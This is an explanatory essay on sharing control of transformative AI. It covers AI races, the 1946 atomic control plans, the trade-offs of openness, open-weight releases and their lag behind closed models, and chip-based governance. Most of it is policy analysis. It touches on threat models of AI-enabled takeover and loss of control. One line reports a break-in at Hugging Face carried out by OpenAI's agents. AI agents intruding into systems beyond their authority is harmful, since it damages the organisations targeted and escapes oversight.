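# Collective and public control of transformative AI: openness, licensing, international bodies and shared ownership

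## What it means to control AI collectively

Collective control of artificial intelligence means that many people or states, or bodies answerable to them, share the decisions about building, releasing and using powerful AI. A few companies now make most of those decisions, within whatever limits their home governments set. Proposals to share control more widely range from publishing research to creating an international agency that would own the most dangerous technology.

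Transformative AI is any kind of AI able to change the economy, security and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as people can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly narrower but more demanding definition, in which AGI performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the estimated chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 was 50%. Expected dates for AGI have since moved closer. According to Rendall and colleagues, many now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here.

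A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change as better ones appear. A developer stores a trained model as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, copy it or train it further. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Lawmakers find it attractive as a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

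"Sharing" AI can mean sharing access, benefits or control. Control here means a say in what companies build and release. A schoolteacher in Nairobi who plans her lessons with a frontier model has access. If her government taxes AI profits and pays each citizen a yearly dividend from them, she also shares in the benefits. But however large the dividend, she has no control if the company can act without consulting her or anyone she voted for when it withdraws the model, changes what it will discuss with children, or starts training a successor that some of its own staff think dangerous.

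### Too much power, or too many competitors

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a note presented as work in progress, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a stark version of the argument about concentrated power. They assume that developers can make an AGI do what they intend. Whoever builds the first one must then decide what it should aim at, and by default the project's governing board has the last word. They also assume that AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows quickly, a process often called an intelligence explosion. For a while, only that project would have superintelligence. It might then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from catching up. The project would in effect be a world government, and would keep its power unless it chose to hand it back.

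The argument depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how well the project can manage without outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that nobody knows these things. If rivals stay only a few months behind, or if a supplier can cut off the project's chips, the argument is much weaker. They also think a private company is the least likely candidate to become a world government, because its own state can monitor and seize it. They tentatively conclude that the danger counts in favour of a government-led project run by several democracies.

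The case for involving several governments includes a toy calculation. If each democratic leader had a 20 percent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to conspire to do it, the chance would fall to 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16 percent. But the multiplication is valid only if the leaders go bad independently. A political mood that brings a strongman to power in one country may well do the same in allied countries, and if the leaders' failings were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 20 percent. Several governments are probably safer than one, though by much less than the calculation implies. Under the proposal, countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, while authoritarian states would get little formal power over the project.

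The second worry is about competition. Two laboratories might each want to spend six months testing a new model but suspect that the other will not wait. Coming second could mean losing the market or, for states, losing power relative to a rival, so each cuts the testing short and both end up with less safety than either wanted. This can happen even if neither laboratory is reckless and their suspicions are mistaken.

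Rendall and colleagues think American rhetoric is already leading the United States into such a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They warn that the United States might lose the race, or that both sides might lose control of the AI itself. The race might also cause a war, because AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile stockpile and each side could misjudge its chances. In their judgement, China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so American policy could provoke it into doing so. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a formal model of races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and in which investing in safety can even raise the risk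 by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

The two worries, concentrated power and racing, call for opposite remedies. Publishing methods and weights keeps any single board from controlling AI, but it adds competitors to the race and narrows the gaps between them. Moving all development into one guarded project would end the race but create the kind of body MacAskill and Hadshar fear. The severity of the conflict depends on the technology. If frontier models are only mildly dangerous, extra competitors add little risk, and if no developer can pull far ahead, a single large project is less worrying. A single project with many owners is one way to try to address both worries, and the United States proposed one for atomic energy in 1946.

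### The atomic precedent

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful use. To prepare an American position, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, which gave the work to five consultants: Tennessee Valley Authority chairman David Lilienthal, physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. After about seven weeks, they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

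The consultants had first tried to make inspection work, with nations promising not to build bombs and inspectors checking that they kept the promise. They unanimously gave this up. Much of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to make a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the product. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. The work would be dreary and resented, and would not attract first-rate people, yet inspectors who did no research themselves could hardly look for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. The worst problem was that a nation that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

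Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations and give it to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of a bomb-maker's three problems: getting the ore, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and making the weapon. So the Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, hold the stockpiles, operate the plutonium reactors and separation plants, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations, firms and universities could do the rest under licence, including work with medical tracers, research reactors, and power reactors running on fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would first "denature" this fuel, adulterating it so that it would not readily explode. Barnard and colleagues estimated that about half of all atomic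 power would be an international monopoly and half would be open to competition.

Inspection remained, but in a smaller role. Geologists would survey the world for ore, and engineers advising a licensed reactor would see what happened inside it. The Authority might have to persuade a body like the International Court before it could enter a suspicious site elsewhere. Inspection was manageable because national uranium mining would itself be a violation, so any national mine would be a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose.

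The consultants also planned for a government breaking the agreement and seizing the plants and stockpiles on its own soil. United Nations guards could not stop a country from taking a plant within its borders, so the consultants wanted the plants and stockpiles spread among nations in a strategic balance that would leave the government's rivals equally supplied.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress would accept him. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority and most of its powers, though he was less specific about how it would control mines. His main addition was a set of fixed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could block such a penalty in the Security Council,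 but Baruch insisted that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Once the whole system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which reversed the order. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the convention would ban atomic weapons at once and require their owners to destroy them within three months of it taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, two committees under the Security Council would handle information exchange and compliance, and the veto would remain. By the end of July, the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko was telling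 a closed committee that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, but several Americans, including Acheson, thought this was the wrong issue to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty and began building bombs, the others could respond with anything up to war, whether or not it vetoed action at the UN.

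The dispute over sequence was more substantive. The American plan started with a worldwide survey of uranium and thorium. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its ore and of its scientific progress. The plan would have made it give up both while the United States kept its bombs and decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Before Baruch, Barnard and colleagues had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, because nothing else would work without it, and had left the date for ending American bomb production to later negotiation. So even their more generous plan required the Soviet Union, the weaker party, to expose itself first, while Gromyko's required the stronger United States to disarm before anyone could check on other countries.

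In late December 1946 the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, and they went no further.

A fairer or better-drafted plan would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an essay on papers from Stalin's archive, shows the Soviet position shifting that autumn. In October a scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification in principle, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But he had started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected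 the US monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that goodwill would not have been enough, because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to foreign scrutiny that its leaders saw as a mortal risk. Hatz reports a comparison by Boudreaux and colleagues, which similarly concludes that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. All this is one case, as Zaidi and Dafoe caution, and it came at the start of the Cold War, but it is still fair evidence that a country with a large lead will find it hard to design a sharing plan its main rival can trust.

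### Where control can take hold

Barnard and colleagues thought nuclear weapons could be controlled because no one could build a bomb without uranium. AI has no single bottleneck of that kind, and the proposals for controlling it apply at six different points.

The first point of control is knowledge, meaning the methods, code and results that developers publish or keep back. Knowledge is hard to restrict. Much AI research is already public, and Soviet spies got secrets out of even Los Alamos, the guarded laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. A model's weights are easier to guard, since they sit in a file that a company can lock up, share with chosen partners or release to everyone. Releasing them to everyone is irreversible because weights, unlike plutonium, are easily copied, and nobody can recall the copies.

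Chips are the AI input most like uranium, because they are physical objects and only a few countries make the most advanced ones and the machines that produce them. Hatz describes several proposals that treat chips as earlier governments treated fissile material. Under one of these, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", participating states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits widely and restrict other states' access to chips. The usual objection, also made against the nuclear regime, is that this divides the world into members and outsiders. Chips also have many harmless uses, so a stock of them is not a warning sign in the way a secret uranium mine would have been.

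Permission means that a developer needs a licence before training or releasing certain models. Someone then has to draw the line between dangerous and safe models. The line drawn for atomic energy in 1946 is a warning, because it relied heavily on denatured fuel. Scientists of the day believed in denaturing, but Zaidi and Dafoe say it was never technically possible. The consultants did foresee that the line would move, and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it.

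Ownership works differently because an owner decides what to build and doesn't have to detect violations by someone else. Widely held shares, government stakes and joint international projects are all forms of ownership, as was the proposed Atomic Development Authority. Finally, rules of conduct bind every developer, whoever owns it, for instance by forbidding systems above an agreed level of capability. Gromyko's proposed ban was such a rule, and the objection raised in 1946, that the parties need a way to detect breaches, also applies to similar rules for AI. Detection is harder when the forbidden act is a computation in an ordinary data centre.

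## Open research as a way to spread control

Open research means publishing methods, code, data and results so that others can reproduce and extend the work. Publication can reduce a laboratory's control over the technology because outsiders can use the methods to build rival systems and the evidence to object to a release. It doesn't give them a vote on what the laboratory builds.

Much of the debate still follows Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote it soon after OpenAI's founders had made openness part of the organisation's identity. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work. He treats openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices, so a laboratory can be open about some and closed about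 others.

### What each kind of openness does

Bostrom thinks almost any openness is good in the short term. Any number of people can use the same algorithm, so free release spreads existing techniques at little cost. He expected the gain to be small because so much was already public.

Over a period long enough for new research, incentives start to matter. If law or custom made every developer publish, companies might spend less on research that competitors could copy. They would still have some reasons to invest, because the inventor of a method gets a head start and the best young researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom cannot tell whether a general rule of openness would speed up or slow down progress, but a single laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed it up a little. He considers faster progress in this period good on balance, despite worries about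 weapons, surveillance and jobs.

The kinds of openness have different effects in the long term, as developers approach superintelligence. Bostrom judges them by how they affect two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get whoever holds the AI to use it for the common good.

Publishing science and source code makes monopoly less likely but also makes the race to develop AI closer. Bostrom sees much the same effects from releasing data, which also raises the problem of users' privacy. Many data sets are useful for only one application, though, so releasing them does less for research in general.

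He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here, because a team gets plenty of objective feedback on its system's capabilities but much less on its safety, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. However, the condition about not revealing too much else is hard to meet. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a standard safety method that also helped turn language models into commercial products.

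Openness about goals and governance attracts support for projects whose aims many people share. It can also reassure competitors, who have less reason to cut corners if they expect to benefit from a rival's success. Openness about capabilities, meaning what a system can do and what its developers expect next, is harder to judge. It helps governments and the public prepare, and helps governments see when they might need to step in. But it also lets competitors see how close they are to each other.

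### The leader's margin

Bostrom's main objection to publishing technical work is that it reduces the time the leading developer can spend on safety without losing its lead. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the gaps between them shrink. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, and that work can't start until the rest of the system is running, a developer with a year's lead can do it and stay in front, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a possibly less careful rival go first. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more developers near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safety measures.

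An obvious answer is to publish now and stop later, since early findings will have spread anyway by the time they matter. Bostrom sees the attraction but objects that a laboratory free to stop publishing has made no credible promise to share advanced AI, and the hope of such sharing was a main reason for wanting openness.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. If that still holds, publishing every company's methods would narrow the gaps between the leading companies less than Bostrom feared, and would do less to dislodge them than advocates of openness hope. Methods matter much more for smaller models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times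 more efficiently than others. But the data end in early 2025 and come mainly from one exam-style benchmark, and Mertens and colleagues expect algorithms to matter more if compute growth slows.

Openness could also shift power between large and small developers. If computing power is the bottleneck, the states and companies that can buy the most of it have the advantage. But if only one last idea is missing, a small group that finds it can combine it with published research and develop transformative AI first.

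Bostrom's overall verdict on openness depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of people die each year, so if superintelligence could greatly extend life, more people now living would die before benefiting with every year of delay. A close race might also spread the benefits widely, and a person gains far more by going from no share of an enormous fortune to a small one than by going from a small share to a large one. Both points favour technical openness for anyone who gives priority to people alive today. If future generations count equally, a few years' delay matters little compared with the loss of humanity's whole future, and Bostrom judges the effect of a tighter race to be negative. But a disaster would also kill people alive today, so the argument from their interests works only if the extra speed adds little risk.

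### A race between two teams

The worry about revealing capabilities comes from a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s*; otherwise there is a disaster.

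A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

In one example, two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability, so they choose 0.8 and 0.7. The stronger team wins because its capability minus its safety level is 0.8, compared with 0.7 for its rival, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

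If both teams instead know both capabilities, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping all precautions, which would give it a score of 1.4. To stay ahead, the stronger team must cut its own safety to about 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.4, the same knowledge would reduce the risk from 20 percent to zero, because the stronger team would know it could take every precaution and still win.

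Knowledge of a rival is therefore dangerous when the race is close and useful when it is not. The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities the two teams might have. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these figures:

| Two teams | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
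| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the bottom row, where enmity is lower, the teams are safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves. Adding competitors increases the three risks in the middle row, to 80, 83 and 83 percent with five teams.

The model does not include published methods. The nearest equivalent is a lower *µ*, which brings the teams closer together and makes cutting safety a more effective way to get ahead. Lowering *µ* from 2 to 1 at full enmity raises the risk in every column, which fits Bostrom's worry about the leader's margin.

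The results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, more safety always means less capability, at a fixed rate. The team with the highest score is certain to win, the winner takes everything, and only the winner's precautions matter. Teams cannot make agreements or check on each other. The column with the lowest risks also assumes that teams don't know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew which approach would work, but it fits poorly with companies that test every new model against its competitors.

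In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replace the assumption of certain victory with an element of luck, so cutting safety only somewhat improves the chance of winning. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when even a small lead is very likely to decide the race, and that otherwise it makes everyone safer.

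The historical cases used by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that public information about rivals' progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have prevented that build-up. But when the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the race really was close, the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases are illustrations, and nobody can measure how decisive an AI race would be. The original result now supports only a warning against advertising a near tie between hostile rivals when a small lead could decide the outcome.

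### What secrecy costs

Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can also be dangerous, because it can undermine the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement. *AI race*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, suggests that the model's conclusion could itself do harm, because teams that believe ignorance is safer may adopt a culture of secrecy. Racing also produces secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to make public debate and cooperation on safety research harder, so mistrust and secrecy could reinforce each other.

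Shared knowledge can also be a reward for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international nuclear agency, describes a pact in which the trailing competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides gain enough to keep the pact without outside enforcement. This openness is selective, however, and the leader would have less to offer if it had already published everything.

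Withholding papers may do little to keep methods from competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that researchers take their expertise with them when they change jobs, even if their contracts forbid them to disclose it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over twelve months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. If they take ideas with them, secrecy keeps methods from universities, regulators and smaller countries, while the main competitors still learn a good deal. The race would then be nearly as close as before, with much less outside scrutiny.

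DeepMind's experience suggests that publishing less may hurt recruitment, which would fit Bostrom's point about young researchers. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its internal review and begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. Its share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. The analysts who compiled the figures think the publication rules may have contributed. But rivals were also offering large sums and shares that staff expected to rise in value, and the figures don't show how much each factor mattered.

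The strongest case for openness is that other people can find mistakes. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers that came with both code and open data rose from 11 to 64 percent. They estimate that the share of results other researchers could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent. The growth in sharing is well established, but the reproducibility estimate is rough because they based it on an earlier test instead of rerunning the experiments. In that test, researchers reproduced six of seven papers that had code and data, and five of fifteen that had only data.

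The largest companies have moved the other way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and a different set of companies, but some developers did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities, so outsiders cannot tell how much any overlap raised the scores.

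AI start-ups publish little in the scientific literature. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (Xu 许悦, 2026) reports on a study of 317 AI companies that had been valued at over a billion dollars while privately held. More than half had never led a scientific paper, and only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their results. A blog post can be just as useful as a paper if it comes with code and data that others can test.

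Companies often object that openness would give away their trade secrets. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that software companies long said the same about computer security. Disclosure increased anyway, and it does not appear to have seriously harmed the industry. The comparison is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a published method for training a dangerous model can't be patched the way a software flaw usually can.

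### Publishing the evidence without the recipe

Few people in this debate want complete openness or complete secrecy. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), a short opinion piece summarising the disagreement among safety researchers, separates strategic information, such as goals and timelines, from technical information. Krakovna would share strategic information freely and grade technical information by risk. Papers and data are less dangerous than code, because reconstructing a working system from a paper is hard. She also suggests releasing the code for a system's objective but withholding the code that pursues it, so that the public could check what the system aims at without being able to build it. This approach suits today's models poorly, because much of their behaviour comes from training data and human ratings and cannot be inferred from a few lines of code.

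More recent proposals concentrate on the evidence behind a company's claim that its model is safe. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most important claims are now the hardest to check. A company may report that outside testers found no dangerous increase in a user's ability to make biological weapons, yet publish neither the test procedure nor the level it counted as dangerous. Their proposal to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has three tiers:

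- By default, authors publish enough for anyone to rerun the test.
- If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the paper carries a public summary.
- If even confidential review is impossible, authors may mention the result but cannot use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

Under the last tier, a company that keeps everything secret loses the right to rely on its claim, which gives it a reason to let someone else look. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar proposal by analogy with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and side effects. The same scheme lets researchers publish their materials later if they immediately announce the result and the reason for the delay.

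Some people have become more cautious about publishing technical methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of algorithms that would let people train powerful models cheaply or give models new abilities. Someone would have to judge each finding before its consequences were clear, and a developer making that judgement could easily confuse protecting the public with protecting its commercial advantage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a workable rule for information about risks. Developers can publish general descriptions, but should first report specific weaknesses to the people who can fix them.

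These rules bind only those who choose to accept them. NeurIPS can reject a company's paper, but the company can still post the same claim on its website. Outside evaluation only partly solves this problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, citing trade secrets. A company may also never release its strongest system. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Publication norms built around papers and product launches would not cover those internal models, which are the most likely to widen a leader's advantage.

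## Releasing model weights to everyone

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run, study and retrain the model. If the company published only its methods, others would have to pay to train a similar model themselves. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, points out that the weights usually come without the training code or data. Users can therefore change the model but can't reproduce how the developer made it. Rivals can also build on the model, so releasing weights cuts into the leader's margin, which was Bostrom's concern, more directly than publishing a paper would.

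A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this, and users can remove the safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, describes the risk as persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous abilities. The institute also sees benefits in open weights that closed models can't match. Users can keep their data on their own machines and rely on a version that no supplier can alter or retire, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

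### What users gain and what developers keep

Open weights give users independence from the developer, and Airbnb is a good example. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the company runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. If Alibaba changed its terms, Airbnb could keep using the copies it has.

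Users are independent of the developer, however, only for the models they have already downloaded. Airbnb has no say in whether Alibaba trains another Qwen, what goes into it, or whether Alibaba releases its weights. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

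Open weights may still restrain developers indirectly, because customers who can leave have some influence over price and terms. Several companies can host the same open model, so none can lock a customer in. This is a large part of the argument in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Some signatories are chip makers and cloud companies that would profit from more people running their own models, but the point about competition still holds.

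Developers that compete by releasing open models still have to pay for training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to attract further investment. Stanford University's HAI institute found Chinese developers trying several ways to earn money from open models and considered their long-term prospects uncertain. A company that gives models away to win customers can stop releasing them once it has those customers.

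The largest open models also need a lot of hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that large models need. Countries without such chips can download smaller models and run them on ordinary servers. Kenya's education ministry could therefore keep a small open model running in Nairobi's schools whatever the model's developer did, but it would have no influence over the frontier models that might transform the country's economy.

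### A lag of several months

How much power and risk open weights spread depends on how good the models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

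Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks general ability and hacking skill separately. AISI tested two leading open models only on hacking, using 70 short tasks and some simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a long attack by itself.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 6 months |
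| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skill | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skill | 6–7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap there seems to have narrowed. But Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The lag also depends on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions that are already public. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer than any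 of these numbers.

The lag between closed and open models gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. When a closed model becomes much better at finding software flaws, its developer can restrict access to trusted organisations, which use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Attackers may later get a similar ability from an open model that nobody monitors. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July the institute could not say whether open models would follow. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview.

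Five months may be enough for a company that updates its software over the internet every week, but many organisations move more slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, objects that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Publishing a security fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

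Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.3's predecessor to help defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's agents. A defender who runs an open model does not have to persuade a company to grant access to a closed one during an emergency. This mainly helps organisations with the staff to use open models.

The lag between closed and open models also limits what a government can achieve by regulating closed developers alone. The White House's voluntary framework, which reviews certain closed models for hacking risk, reportedly leaves out open ones. If a stricter rule made closed developers withhold a new hacking ability from the public for a year, open developers would release it after six or seven months at their present pace. For the rest of the year, the rule would bind only the companies that can monitor their users.

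That calculation depends on open developers making progress independently. US security agencies accuse several of the leading Chinese ones of industrial-scale distillation, which means training models on the outputs of stronger American models. If distillation explains much of the recent progress, keeping a closed model off the market would slow open models too. The rule would then provide more time than the present lag suggests, though nobody outside the companies knows how much more.

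### Would restricting open weights backfire?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights could make AI less safe. People who can't get open models may use unapproved tools, rely more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators. In each case the authorities would see less of what people do with AI.

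The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both involve people evading restrictions, but neither compares a country that restricted open weights with one that did not. They make displacement plausible but do not show whether it would cancel out the benefit of keeping a dangerous model out of circulation.

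Gomes also compares weights with encryption software. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because anyone could copy the code. The comparison works for models that are already public, but less well for the next frontier model. A programmer could write encryption software on a home computer, whereas few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. A government therefore has a chance to restrict those organisations before they release the weights, but loses it once the weights are public.

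Gomes would control the hardware that runs AI models instead of restricting their weights. New AI chips would contain a tamper-resistant component that could prove facts about a computation, such as how much training compute it used, without exposing the model. The initial rules would require chips to keep signed records of large training runs and to check in periodically with an authority or lose some of their capability. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, to prevent unauthorised copying.

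An international body would oversee the scheme, and serious or repeated violators could lose access to "governed compute pools". Gomes says little about who would own these pools or how they would work, but gives more detail on a monitored cloud service, whose subsidised access would give people a reason to stay where auditors can see them. Gomes would use this service alongside restrictions, and expects the combination to keep more activity visible than restrictions alone.

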